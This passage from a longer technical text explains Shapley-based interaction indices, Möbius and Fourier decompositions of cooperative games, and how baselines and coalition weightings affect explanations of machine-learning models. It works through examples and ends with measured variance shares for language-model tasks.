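I_ST(S) = (k/n) Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} Δ_S v(T) / C(n−1, |T|), for |S| = k.

In Möbius terms, each k-member group S receives a(S) plus a(T)/C(|T|, k) from every larger group T that contains it. As with the Shapley value, these shares come from averaging over orders of arrival. In each order, the last k members of T to arrive receive all of a(T), so averaging divides it equally among the k-member groups inside T.

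At order two in the running example, the singles A, B and C score 4, 2 and 0. Each pair receives a third of the triple's −1, so AB scores 3.67, AC −0.33 and BC 2.67. The six scores add up to 12.

The index is named after the Taylor series. Let g(x) be the expected worth when each player is present with probability x. In the running example, g(x) = 6x + 7x² − x³, so g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 12. The first-order term of the Taylor expansion around x = 0 is 6x, which at x = 1 equals 6, the sum of the single scores. The remainder at x = 1 is 7 − 1 = 6, the sum of the pair scores.

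Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the index to a sentiment classifier for film reviews, a random forest that predicts house prices and a model that answers questions about a paragraph. In the review "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction caused by the negation accounts for 78% of the total change in score. In the house-price model, most of the influential pairs are substitutes, which the researchers attribute to correlated features. For the text models, they first selected a few influential words with a method that needs less computation and computed interactions only among those, so they could have missed interactions between words that are unimportant individually.

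### n-Shapley values

Another way to restore efficiency is to keep the Shapley interaction index for the largest groups and correct the smaller ones. At order two, we subtract half of each pair score from each of its members' Shapley values:

Φ_i = φ_i − ½ Σ_{j ≠ i} I_Sh(ij)

For A, this gives 5.67 − ½(3.5 − 0.5) = 4.17. B gets 2.17 and C gets 0.17. The pairs stay at 3.5, −0.5 and 2.5, and the total is 12.

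Bordt and von Luxburg extended the correction to any order in 2023 as n-Shapley values, where n is the top order, not the number of players. Each one-step rise in the top order adds to every smaller group's score a fixed multiple of the sum of the new top-order scores of the groups containing it. The multiple is −1/2 for groups one member smaller and +1/6 for groups two members smaller. In the running example, going to order three changes AB to 3.5 − ½(−1) = 4 and A to 4.17 + (−1)/6 = 4, which are their Möbius coefficients. Muschalik and colleagues note that n-Shapley values, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap all equal the Shapley value at order one and the Möbius coefficients when the top order equals the number of players.

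### The Shapley value as a least-squares fit

The remaining indices come from treating the scores as a prediction of the game. If we give each player a number φ_i and predict the worth of a coalition as v(∅) plus the sum of its members' numbers, most predictions will be wrong unless the game is additive. We can look for the numbers that minimize the weighted squared error

Σ_{∅ ≠ S ≠ N} μ(S) · [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i ∈ S} φ_i ]²

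while making the prediction for the full set N exact. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the solution is the Shapley value if the weights are

μ(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ].

These weights, called the Shapley kernel, are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 11 players, a coalition of one gets 126 times the weight of a coalition of five.

The proof needs only a comparison between two players, i and j. At the minimum, moving a little value from j to i cannot reduce the error. This leaves the prediction for N unchanged and affects only coalitions that contain exactly one of the two players. We can write these coalitions as T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}, where T contains neither player. Setting the change in the error to zero shows that φ_i − φ_j must be the weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) over all such T. The kernel weight of either coalition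 simplifies to 1/[n · C(n−2, |T|)], so each size of T has the same total weight.

Subtracting the Shapley value of j from that of i cancels the terms in v(T) and v(T ∪ {i, j}) and leaves v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) with weight 1/[(n − 1) · C(n−2, |T|)], which gives the same average. The fitted numbers and the Shapley values therefore have the same differences and the same sum, so they are equal. For A and B in the running example, the average is [(4 − 2) + (4 − 5)]/2 = 0.5, which matches 5.67 − 5.17.

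Changing the weights changes the solution. If every coalition counts equally and the prediction need not be exact at the empty and full sets, the solution is the Banzhaf value. In the running example, the fitted coefficients for A, B and C are 5.75, 5.25 and 1.25, with a constant of −1.5, so the prediction for ABC is 10.75 rather than its actual value of 12.

### Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) extend the same fit to groups in *Faith-Shap*. They predict v(S) as the sum of the scores of all groups of up to k members inside S, including the empty group, and choose the scores that minimize the weighted squared error. They call any index that solves such a problem for some set of weights a Faith-Interaction index. Only the empty set and N can have infinite weights, and an infinite weight means that the prediction must be exact.

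All these indices are linear. They are symmetric exactly when the weights depend only on coalition size, and efficient exactly when the weights of the empty set and N are infinite. Adding the dummy axiom leaves only one set of weights, the Shapley kernel, which gives Faith-Shap. Replacing efficiency with 2-efficiency, the merger property of the Banzhaf value, forces every coalition to have the same weight and gives Faith-Banzhaf. Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman had already studied this unweighted fit. *Approximations of Lovasz extensions and their induced interaction index* (2007) notes that the fit can define the Banzhaf interaction index without axioms, because its top-order scores equal those of the index.

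Faith-Shap also has a Möbius form. For |S| ≤ k,

I_FS(S) = a(S) + (−1)^(k−|S|) · [ |S| / (k + |S|) ] · C(k, |S|) · Σ_{T ⊋ S, |T| > k} [ C(|T|−1, k) / C(|T|+k−1, k+|S|) ] · a(T).

At order two, with t the size of T, each pair inside T receives a share 6/[t(t + 1)] of a(T), and each single player receives −2(t − 2)/[t(t + 1)]. For t = 3, these shares are 1/2 and −1/6, so the triple's coefficient of −1 lowers each pair by 0.5 and raises each single player by about 0.17.

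| Scores at order two | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 5.67 | 5.17 | 1.17 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3.67 | −0.33 | 2.67 | 12 |
| n-Shapley | 4.17 | 2.17 | 0.17 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Faith-Shap | 4.17 | 2.17 | 0.17 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 4.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 12.25 |

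Faith-Banzhaf also has a score of −0.125 for the empty group. We can check three of these sets of scores by using them to predict the original worths.

| Worth | ∅ | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9.67 | 3.67 | 4.67 | 12 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 4.17 | 2.17 | 0.17 | 9.83 | 3.83 | 4.83 | 12 |
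| Faith-Banzhaf | −0.13 | 4.13 | 2.13 | 0.13 | 9.88 | 3.88 | 4.88 | 12.13 |

Shapley-Taylor is exact for single-player coalitions and off by 1/3 on each pair. Faith-Shap is off by 1/6 on each of the six coalitions between the empty and full ones, and Faith-Banzhaf is off by 1/8 on all eight coalitions.

### Where a large group's effect goes

n-Shapley and Faith-Shap agree in this game only because it is so small. They assign the same shares of a triple's coefficient, and the game has no larger group. To see how they separate, suppose that a group T has a coefficient of 1 and every other coefficient is zero. The table shows the score at order two of each single player in T, followed by the score of each pair in T.

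| Size of T | Shapley-Taylor | n-Shapley | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 and 0.333 | −0.167 and 0.500 | −0.167 and 0.500 | −0.250 and 0.500 |
| 4 | 0 and 0.167 | −0.250 and 0.333 | −0.200 and 0.300 | −0.250 and 0.250 |
| 10 | 0 and 0.022 | −0.400 and 0.111 | −0.145 and 0.055 | −0.016 and 0.004 |

When T has ten players, Shapley-Taylor gives its 45 pairs a total of 1, Faith-Shap about 2.5 and n-Shapley 5. In Faith-Shap and n-Shapley, negative scores for the ten single players bring the total back to 1. Faith-Banzhaf gives the group almost no weight, because only one in 1,024 coalitions of these players contains all ten. Muschalik and colleagues note that n-Shapley at order two also solves a least-squares problem, but with slightly different weights from the Shapley kernel.

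The pair columns differ because the indices weight the presence probability x differently. For pairs at order two, Shapley-Taylor averages the expected derivative with density 2(1 − x), which favours nearly empty coalitions. n-Shapley uses the uniform density, Faith-Shap uses 6x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 1/2, and Faith-Banzhaf uses only x = 1/2. A large set T contributes most when x is close to 1, where Shapley-Taylor puts little weight.

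The negative single scores are corrections in a formula and don't mean that a player does harm, since no player in this game ever lowers the worth of any coalition. Dhamdhere and colleagues make a similar point with the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where they expect each single effect to be 1. The corrected Shapley interaction index gives 1 − c/6, which is negative once c exceeds 6. (They print 1 − c/3, but their own formula gives 1 − c/6.) Shapley-Taylor gives 1 for each player and c/3 for each pair.

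### Eleven workers

Tsai and colleagues constructed a game in which the indices give the interaction different signs. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, and each pair in the team lowers the team's worth by p because the two may fail to cooperate. A team of s ≥ 2 people is therefore worth s − p·s(s − 1)/2, and a lone worker is worth 0. Tsai and colleagues expect a good order-two summary to score each person at about 1 and each pair at about −p. The scores for p = 0.1 are as follows, and the last column gives the worth they predict for a team of five, whose actual worth is 4.

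| Index | Each person | Each pair | Prediction for a team of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| n-Shapley | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 3.9 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 4.0 |

The plain Shapley interaction index gives the same scores as n-Shapley here, because the pair scores are zero and there is nothing to correct.

The indices disagree because they weight the pair's discrete derivatives differently. Two people who join an empty team have a joint effect of 1.9, because neither can do anything alone. If one person is already there, the effect is −1.1, since either newcomer would have been enough to start the task. In larger teams it is always −0.1. The empty team receives 18% of the weight under Shapley-Taylor, 10% under the Shapley index, 4.5% under Faith-Shap and 0.2% under Faith-Banzhaf. These differences are enough to move the average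 from positive to negative.

With p = 0.2 the full team is worth exactly 0, and Shapley-Taylor scores every person and every pair at 0, although a team of five is worth 3. Faith-Shap still gives 0.95 for each person and −0.191 for each pair. Its main error is that it values a lone worker at 0.95 instead of 0. Tsai and colleagues describe the game as having order two, but the rule that a lone worker produces nothing gives every group of t ≥ 3 people, up to the full eleven, a coefficient of t or −t. These coefficients almost cancel in most coalitions, so singles and pairs can still fit the game well.

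The game suits Faith-Shap because its pattern is smooth except for one unusual step at the bottom. Shapley-Taylor defines individual effects by that step alone, so its pair scores must account for the rest. A second game by Tsai and colleagues has the same structure. In it, a family of 11 builds wind turbines, and the cost per turbine falls as more are built. The first turbine is free, and the profit from each further one grows slowly. The pair scores are −0.29 for Shapley-Taylor and −0.12 for the Shapley index, compared with 0.07 for Faith-Shap and 0.09 for Faith-Banzhaf.

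### Choosing among the axioms

Tsai and colleagues argue that the recursive and interaction distribution axioms are less natural than Shapley's own, because their main purpose is to make the index unique. The partnership axiom largely answers this objection for the Shapley interaction index, since it has a plain meaning and yields the same scores. The index still lacks efficiency, but whether this matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to know whether two features tend to reinforce or duplicate each other, averaged over contexts of every size, doesn't need the scores to add up to a total, and the Shapley interaction index measures this directly. The Banzhaf index measures the same thing when about half the other players are present.

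It is a mistake to read single scores as effects separate from the pair scores next to them. *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (Alsaidi, Mahlaoui and colleagues, 2026) fits a 2-additive game to the records of 222 patients to detect a rare immune disorder, with Shapley interaction indices as the model's coefficients. The paper interprets a symptom's own coefficient as its "independent contribution", but that coefficient is a Shapley value, which includes half of each pair effect involving the symptom. The effect of the symptom alone is its Möbius coefficient, which the order-two Shapley-Taylor index gives as the single score.

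The main criticism of Shapley-Taylor is that it favours the top order. Its lower-order scores ignore every coalition except the smallest, and its top-order scores take in all the remaining effects. Dhamdhere and colleagues concede that the top-order scores mix effects from groups of different sizes, and reply that the mixing decreases as k grows, though the explanation gets longer. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) defends this split by comparing it to a Taylor series, since the lower-order scores capture only what belongs to each group and the top-order scores act as the remainder.

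Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, give the Shapley-Taylor index a meaning that does not depend on the interaction distribution axiom. They treat a player's Shapley value as the payoff of a new game among the other players. A's Shapley value is 4 when A is alone, 6 when only B joins, 4 when only C joins and 5.67 when both do. The Shapley values of B and C in this new game are 1.83 and −0.17, so A's 5.67 consists of 4 from A itself, 1.83 from B's influence and −0.17 from C's. Doubling the last two numbers gives the Shapley-Taylor scores of AB and AC. At order two, a player's own score and half its pair scores also add up to its Shapley value under n-Shapley and Faith-Shap, so this property does not favour Shapley-Taylor.

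Faith-Shap's scores are meant to reproduce the game across all coalitions, so we can check them. Its uniqueness also depends on requiring the index to solve a least-squares problem. This requirement is easier to defend than the recursive axiom because the Shapley value already satisfies it, but the scores still don't measure the effects of particular groups. In a majority vote among three people, Faith-Shap gives each voter 1/3 and each pair 0. This is the best fit available, but it misses the worth of each of the six intermediate coalitions by 1/3. Shapley-Taylor gives each voter 0 and each pair 1/3, which correctly predicts that a lone voter has a worth of 0 but predicts only 1/3 for a winning pair, whose actual worth is 1.

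Faith-Shap is the better choice for approximating the model on masked inputs with a short formula. Faith-Banzhaf is better if typical, half-masked inputs matter more than the exact prediction for the full input. Shapley-Taylor suits someone who wants to know what small groups do by themselves and needs the scores to add up to the correct total. n-Shapley is a compromise for those who want the top-order scores to remain average interactions.

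If a game has no effects above the top order, all four choices give the Möbius coefficients. Any disagreement between them therefore indicates higher-order effects, but agreement does not rule them out, since n-Shapley and Faith-Shap coincide in the running example even though it has a three-way interaction.

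## What counts as low order: the Fourier basis, the baseline and the weighting of coalitions

Whether small groups dominate a game depends on how we measure the contribution of each order. In the running example, the Möbius coefficients of the single players add up to 6, those of the pairs to 7 and that of the triple to −1. Pairs therefore account for 7 of the 12 units that the full coalition is worth. But a model that gives each player a fixed number and ignores interactions still explains 92.9% of the variance in worth across the eight coalitions. The results differ because the Möbius sum starts from the empty coalition and gives the worth of the full one, whereas the variance covers all eight coalitions.

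### The Fourier transform of a game

The variance figure comes from the Fourier transform, also known as the Walsh-Hadamard transform. It writes a game as a sum of parity functions instead of unanimity games. The parity function of a group S equals +1 for coalitions that contain an even number of its members and −1 for the others:

χ_S(T) = (−1)^{|S ∩ T|}

The game and its Fourier coefficients F(S) determine each other:

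v(T) = Σ_S F(S) χ_S(T)

F(S) = 2^{−n} Σ_T (−1)^{|S ∩ T|} v(T)

F(∅) is the average worth of all coalitions. A's Banzhaf value, 5.75, is the average worth of the coalitions with A minus the average worth of those without A, and F(A) is minus half of this difference, or −2.875. A helpful player has a negative coefficient because the parity function is −1 when the player is present.

| Group | ∅ | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
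|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient a | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Fourier coefficient F | 4.625 | −2.875 | −2.625 | −0.625 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

Parity functions are orthogonal. The product of the parity functions of two different groups is the parity function of the players who belong to exactly one of them, and it averages to zero because half of all coalitions contain an even number of those players. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016) point out in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* that unanimity games lack this property. The product of the games for players A and B is the game for the pair AB, whose average is 1/4.

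Because the Fourier basis is orthogonal, the variance of v over equally weighted coalitions is the sum of F(S)² over all non-empty groups. In the running example, the single players contribute 15.55 (92.9%), the pairs 1.17 (7.0%) and the triple 0.02 (0.1%), for a total of 16.73.

It also means that dropping every coefficient above order k gives the best approximation of order k, and that its squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients. Faithfulness, or R², is the share of the variance over masked inputs that an approximation reproduces. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines it with equal weight on every coalition, so the best possible R² at order k equals the variance share of orders one to k. The best fit under these weights is Faith-Banzhaf. At order two, it was off by 1/8 on each of the eight worths, the absolute value of F(ABC).

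Fourier coefficients are also less sensitive to noise than Möbius coefficients. Each Fourier coefficient averages all 2^n worths with plus or minus signs, so independent errors of variance σ² give it an error variance of σ²/2^n, whatever its order. The Möbius coefficient of a coalition S has an error variance of 2^{|S|} σ². Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report that an earlier method for recovering a few large Möbius coefficients failed in practice because of this amplification, so they switched to the Fourier basis for *SPEX*, an algorithm for finding interactions in long inputs. The Fourier basis also helps in estimating the Shapley value, which depends only on the odd part of a game, the sum of its odd-order Fourier terms.

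### Converting between the two bases

A player's presence variable x_i is 0 or 1, and its parity function is 1 − 2x_i. Hence x_i = (1 − χ_i)/2. The unanimity game of a group T is the product of these expressions over its members. Multiplying out gives 2^{|T|} parity functions, one for each subset of T, each with a coefficient of 2^{−|T|} or −2^{−|T|}. Adding up over all groups T gives

F(S) = (−1)^{|S|} Σ_{T ⊇ S} 2^{−|T|} a(T)

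For A this is −(4/2 + 4/4 + 0/4 − 1/8) = −2.875, as before. Substituting 1 − 2x_i for each χ_i gives the reverse formula:

a(S) = (−2)^{|S|} Σ_{T ⊇ S} F(T)

Grabisch and Labreuche also derive F(S) = (−1/2)^{|S|} I_Bz(S), where I_Bz is the Banzhaf interaction index. The index of AB is 3.5, so F(AB) = 3.5/4 = 0.875.

In both conversions, the coefficient of S depends only on the coefficients of S and the larger groups that contain it. If no group above order k has a nonzero Möbius coefficient, then none has a nonzero Fourier coefficient, and vice versa. The highest order is therefore the same in both bases, and a k-additive game can be recognised in either. Below that order, the same game can have very different coefficients in the two bases.

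Even a pure pair effect looks mostly additive in the Fourier basis. The AND of two players has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient, which is 1. Its Fourier coefficients for the first player, the second player and the pair are all 1/4 in size, so the first-order terms account for two thirds of the variance. These terms appear because each player's presence changes the expected worth even when we don't know whether the other is present. For example, learning that the first player is present raises it from 1/4 to 1/2.

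The effect grows when many pairs overlap. Suppose a game has 100 players and v(S) = (|S|/100)². Expanding the square gives each player a Möbius coefficient of 0.0001 and each of the 4,950 pairs a coefficient of 0.0002. Pairs therefore account for 99% of the worth of the full coalition. In the Fourier basis, each player has a coefficient of −0.005 and each pair has 0.00005. The squared coefficients add up to 0.0025 for the players and about 0.0000124 for the pairs, so pairs account for about 0.5% of the variance.

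The two figures are compatible because a random coalition of 100 players nearly always has between 35 and 65 members, and over that range the squared curve is almost a straight line. The best additive fit therefore has an R² of 99.5%, even though it predicts 0.75 for the full coalition, which is worth 1, and −0.25 for the empty one, which is worth 0. The Shapley values, 0.01 per player, sum to the exact worth of the full coalition but predict 0.5 for a coalition of 50, which is worth 0.25.

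Whether a game is sparse, like whether it is low order, depends on the basis. The parity function of all n players has one non-zero Fourier coefficient, equal to 1, but its Möbius coefficients are (−2)^{|S|}, so all 2^n of them are non-zero. With ten players, every coalition's worth is 1 or −1, yet the Möbius coefficient of the full group is 1,024. The AND of ten players has one non-zero Möbius coefficient and 1,024 non-zero Fourier coefficients, each 1/1,024 in absolute value.

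### How often a coalition contains a group

The Fourier shares weight all coalitions equally, so large ANDs barely affect them. A coalition drawn uniformly at random contains each player independently with probability 1/2, so it contains all k members of a group with probability 2^{−k}. For a group of ten, that is about one coalition in a thousand.

Suppose instead that we draw a size from 0 to n, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. Equivalently, we can shuffle the n players together with a marker and take the players who come before the marker. The coalition contains a given group of k players exactly when the marker comes after all of them. Each of these k + 1 items is equally likely to come last, so the probability is 1/(k + 1), or 1/11 for a group of ten.

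The Shapley kernel, the weighting under which an additive fit gives the Shapley value, puts even more weight on very small and very large coalitions. With 100 players, almost a tenth of its total weight is on the coalitions that lack exactly one player. The table gives the probability under each weighting that a coalition contains every player in a given group.

| Size of group | All coalitions equal | All sizes equal | Shapley kernel, 100 players |
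|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 36% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 17% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 4.8% | 16% |

*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to power indices for explaining models, describes the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf weights as an assumption about which coalitions are more likely or more relevant. This assumption also affects how additive a game appears. Suppose ten players each add 0.1 and the full group earns a bonus of 1. The bonus is a ten-player AND and makes up half of the full coalition's worth of 2. The table gives the R² of the best additive fit under three weightings of the coalitions.

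| Coalitions counted | How often the bonus appears | R² of the best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| All coalitions equally | 0.1% | 96% |
| All sizes equally | 9% | 77% |
| Each player present with probability 0.9 | 35% | 70% |

A researcher would conclude that this game is almost purely additive after masking half the players at random, but not after masking only a tenth of them. The conclusion is correct for typical half-masked inputs, but an additive approximation based on them misses half the value of the full input.

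Changing the weights can also shift an interaction's variance to a lower order. When all coalitions count equally, order one holds only 1% of the variance of a ten-player AND taken alone. When each player is present with probability 0.9, order one holds 59%, because nearly all the weight falls on coalitions that are complete or lack one or two members, and any missing member makes the AND zero. Weights that make a large AND more visible therefore also make it look more additive, although in the game above the greater visibility has the larger effect.

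We can split the variance exactly among the groups whenever players are present independently, even if their probability p of being present is not 1/2. The basis functions are then products of x_i − p. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), which computes interactions for models built from decision trees, uses the weighted Banzhaf value, the corresponding generalisation of the Banzhaf index.

Shapley-type weights don't allow such a split. If all sizes are equally likely, a coalition that contains one player is probably large and so more likely to contain another. Two players are both present with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4, so their presence has a correlation of 1/3. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) notes that this correlation makes the product basis non-orthogonal under the Shapley kernel, so the gain in fit from one order to the next no longer measures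 a separate share of variance. We can still compute the R² of the best fit at each order. For the game (|S|/100)², the share of variance that no additive fit can reproduce is 0.5% when all coalitions count equally and 6.4% when all sizes count equally.

Grabisch and Labreuche consider players that are partly present, as when a criterion in a decision is partly satisfied. Each player's degree of presence varies independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a group S contributes F(S)²/3^{|S|} to the variance. In the running example, order one then accounts for 97.5% of the variance instead of 92.9%. The game's worths are the same, but most inputs are now away from the corners, where every player is fully present or fully absent and interactions matter most.

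The weighting of coalitions should depend on what the explanation is for. Equal weights are suitable for predicting the model's output on heavily masked inputs, and they divide the variance cleanly, but they are a poor test of whether large groups of players matter to the original input. Coalitions that lack only a few players are more informative about this, and they are closer to ordinary inputs than a sentence with half its words removed.

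### Exchanging present and absent

The Möbius transform begins with the empty coalition and adds players. We can just as well begin with the full coalition and remove them. This gives the co-Möbius transform, the discrete derivative of S when all other players are present:

ã(S) = Δ_S v(N∖S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} a(T)

In the running example, the co-Möbius coefficients of A, B and C are 7, 8 and 2. Those of AB, AC and BC are 3, −1 and 2, and that of ABC is still −1. To compute worths by removing players from the full coalition, we multiply the coefficient of each coalition S by (−1)^{|S|}. Removing all three players changes the worth by −17 from single effects, +4 from pairs and +1 from the triple, for a total of −12. Pairs are a small part of the game when we remove players, although they were the largest part when we added them.

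This exchange also turns ORs into ANDs. An OR of ten players is worth 1 unless all ten are absent, so in terms of absences it is 1 minus an AND. It needs 1,023 Möbius coefficients when we start from the empty coalition, but only a constant and one coefficient when we start from the full one. An AND becomes equally complicated when we start from the full coalition, because in terms of absences it is 1 minus an OR.

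For a masked model, exchanging present and absent means swapping the baseline and the input. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) treats the baseline values as the input and the original values as the mask to show that an OR interaction is a special kind of AND interaction. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) splits a model's output into two games. It computes the Möbius coefficients of one directly and those of the other after exchanging present and absent, so an OR term is active when at least one member of its group is present.

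Combining ANDs and ORs can shorten a description considerably. But any game can be written entirely with ANDs, entirely with ORs, or with any of infinitely many mixtures of the two, so the number of terms depends on the chosen split as well as on the model.

The Fourier coefficients are much less sensitive to the starting point. Exchanging present and absent multiplies F(S) by (−1)^{|S|}, which leaves every square unchanged. Kang and colleagues use the more general fact that exchanging present and absent for any subset of the players changes only signs. An AND and an OR of the same players therefore have the same variance at every order. Butler and colleagues derive a formula for OR terms from Fourier coefficients, which differs from the formula for Möbius coefficients only in its signs.

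The starting point matters for single words too. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) examined a sentiment classifier on the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative effect when it was the only word present and a positive effect when all the other words were present, where it reverses the meaning of "bad".

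A related choice arises when the players are internal features of a network. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's internal activity as a sum of many features, leaving a remainder. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* keeps the remainder and all unselected features in place for every coalition, so the full coalition is the network's original state. The alternative is to rebuild the state from the selected features alone, which makes the remainder act like a player who is always absent instead of always present. In the running example, making C always absent instead of always present changes the pair effect of A and B from 3 to 4.

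### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) is a statistical method that splits a function of several variables into effects of single variables, pairs and larger groups. The effect of a group S at an input x is the average output when we fix the variables in S to their values in x and draw the others from a reference distribution, minus the effects of all smaller subsets of S. The Möbius transform uses the same inclusion-exclusion. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, for a game made by masking variables of x, the Möbius coefficient of S equals the functional ANOVA effect of S at x.

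We can also apply functional ANOVA to the game, treating it as a function of n presence variables. If the reference is the empty coalition, the effect of S at a coalition T is a(S) when T contains S and 0 otherwise. If the reference includes each player with probability 1/2, the effect is F(S)χ_S(T). The Möbius and Fourier transforms are therefore the same decomposition with different references, and the co-Möbius transform uses the full coalition as its reference.

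When the players are the model's inputs, the three rules for filling in absent values (a fixed baseline, marginal averaging and conditional averaging) can give different decompositions. Fumagalli and colleagues show that marginal and conditional averaging agree if the inputs are independent. If the model is also linear in each input separately, both agree with a fixed baseline at the input averages. Otherwise, the rules can disagree even about the order of a model.

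Two inputs are drawn from a normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. We explain the predictions of two models, one that adds the inputs and one that multiplies them, when both inputs equal 1. The formulas of Fumagalli and colleagues give these effects.

| Model | Absent inputs | Constant | Each input | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | Baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
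| x₁ + x₂ | Marginal average | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | Conditional average | 0 | 1.9 | −1.8 |
| x₁ · x₂ | Baseline of 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ · x₂ | Marginal average | 0.9 | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| x₁ · x₂ | Conditional average | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

Conditional averaging creates an interaction in the additive model, although the formula has none. Learning that x₁ is 1 suggests that x₂ is about 0.9, so each input alone already accounts for almost the whole output of 2. The pair effect of −1.8 removes this double counting, which comes from redundancy in the data. In the product model, conditional averaging almost removes an interaction that is present in the formula. Either input alone predicts an output of 0.9, which is also the average output, so only 0.1 is left for the pair.

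Marginal averaging leaves the additive model additive, but it makes the pair effect in the product model almost twice the output. It combines x₁ = 1 with values of x₂ drawn from all the data, including values that hardly ever occur with x₁ = 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland objected to marginal averaging because such combinations can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated inputs.

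The distortion grows with the number of inputs. Fumagalli and colleagues tested the formula 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with a fourth, unused input, at the point where all four inputs equal 1. At a correlation of 0.9, conditional averaging gave all four inputs similarly high single effects. For the exact formula, the single effects are 6.5 for each of the three used inputs and 6.4 for the unused one. The output of 8 exceeds its average by only 7.1, so the interactions must sum to about −18.8. Someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that the model depends on strong interactions, although most of its output comes from the three additive terms.

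A fixed baseline avoids the influence of correlations, but its position affects the balance between orders. In the product model, the pair effect is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the baseline values. For the input (1, 1), setting both baseline values to 0 gives a pair effect of 1. Setting both to 0.9 gives a pair effect of 0.01 and single effects of 0.09 each, so the constant of 0.81 makes up most of the output. In a model that is linear in each input, a pair effect shrinks with the product of two distances and a triple effect with the product of three. A baseline close to the input therefore makes almost any such model look nearly additive. Blurring an image slightly instead of replacing it with grey has the same effect.

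Functional ANOVA also splits the variance over a whole dataset. Fumagalli and colleagues define a game in which the worth of S is the variance of the model's average output given the inputs in S. If the inputs are independent, the Möbius coefficient of each group is the variance of that group's effect, so it cannot be negative. If they are correlated, covariances between the effects enter the coefficients. In a model trained on California house prices, using marginal averaging, they found a negative pair coefficient for latitude and longitude, which they interpret as redundancy. The negative sign points to the correlation between the two coordinates, which comes from the slant of the state. The price could still depend on the exact location, for which the model needs both coordinates.

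## How much of measured games lies in low orders

Most of the measurements below weight all coalitions equally when computing each order's share of the variance, so they describe inputs with about half the players masked. In those games, single players and pairs together usually explain between half and nearly all of the variance, depending mainly on the task.

The word "order" has a second meaning in this literature. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the order of a pair effect is the number of other players present when researchers measure it. A "low-order" interaction in this sense is a pair effect measured with few other players present, so such results provide little evidence about the size of the groups that matter.

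### Language models, order by order

When Kang and colleagues tested SPEX, they also fitted models of a fixed order to the same games, which shows how much each order adds. They used three tasks:

- Film reviews, with words as players. The worth of a coalition is the raw score that DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, gives to the positive class.
- HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as players.
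- DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, with words as players.

For the two question-answering tasks, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model first answers from the full text. The worth of a coalition then measures how likely the model is to give the same answer from only the unmasked text. Kang and colleagues tested each fit on 10,000 random masks per input. The table shows the average R² of the best fits they obtained, with all coalitions weighted equally.

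| Task | Players | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | | |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | | |
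| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | | |

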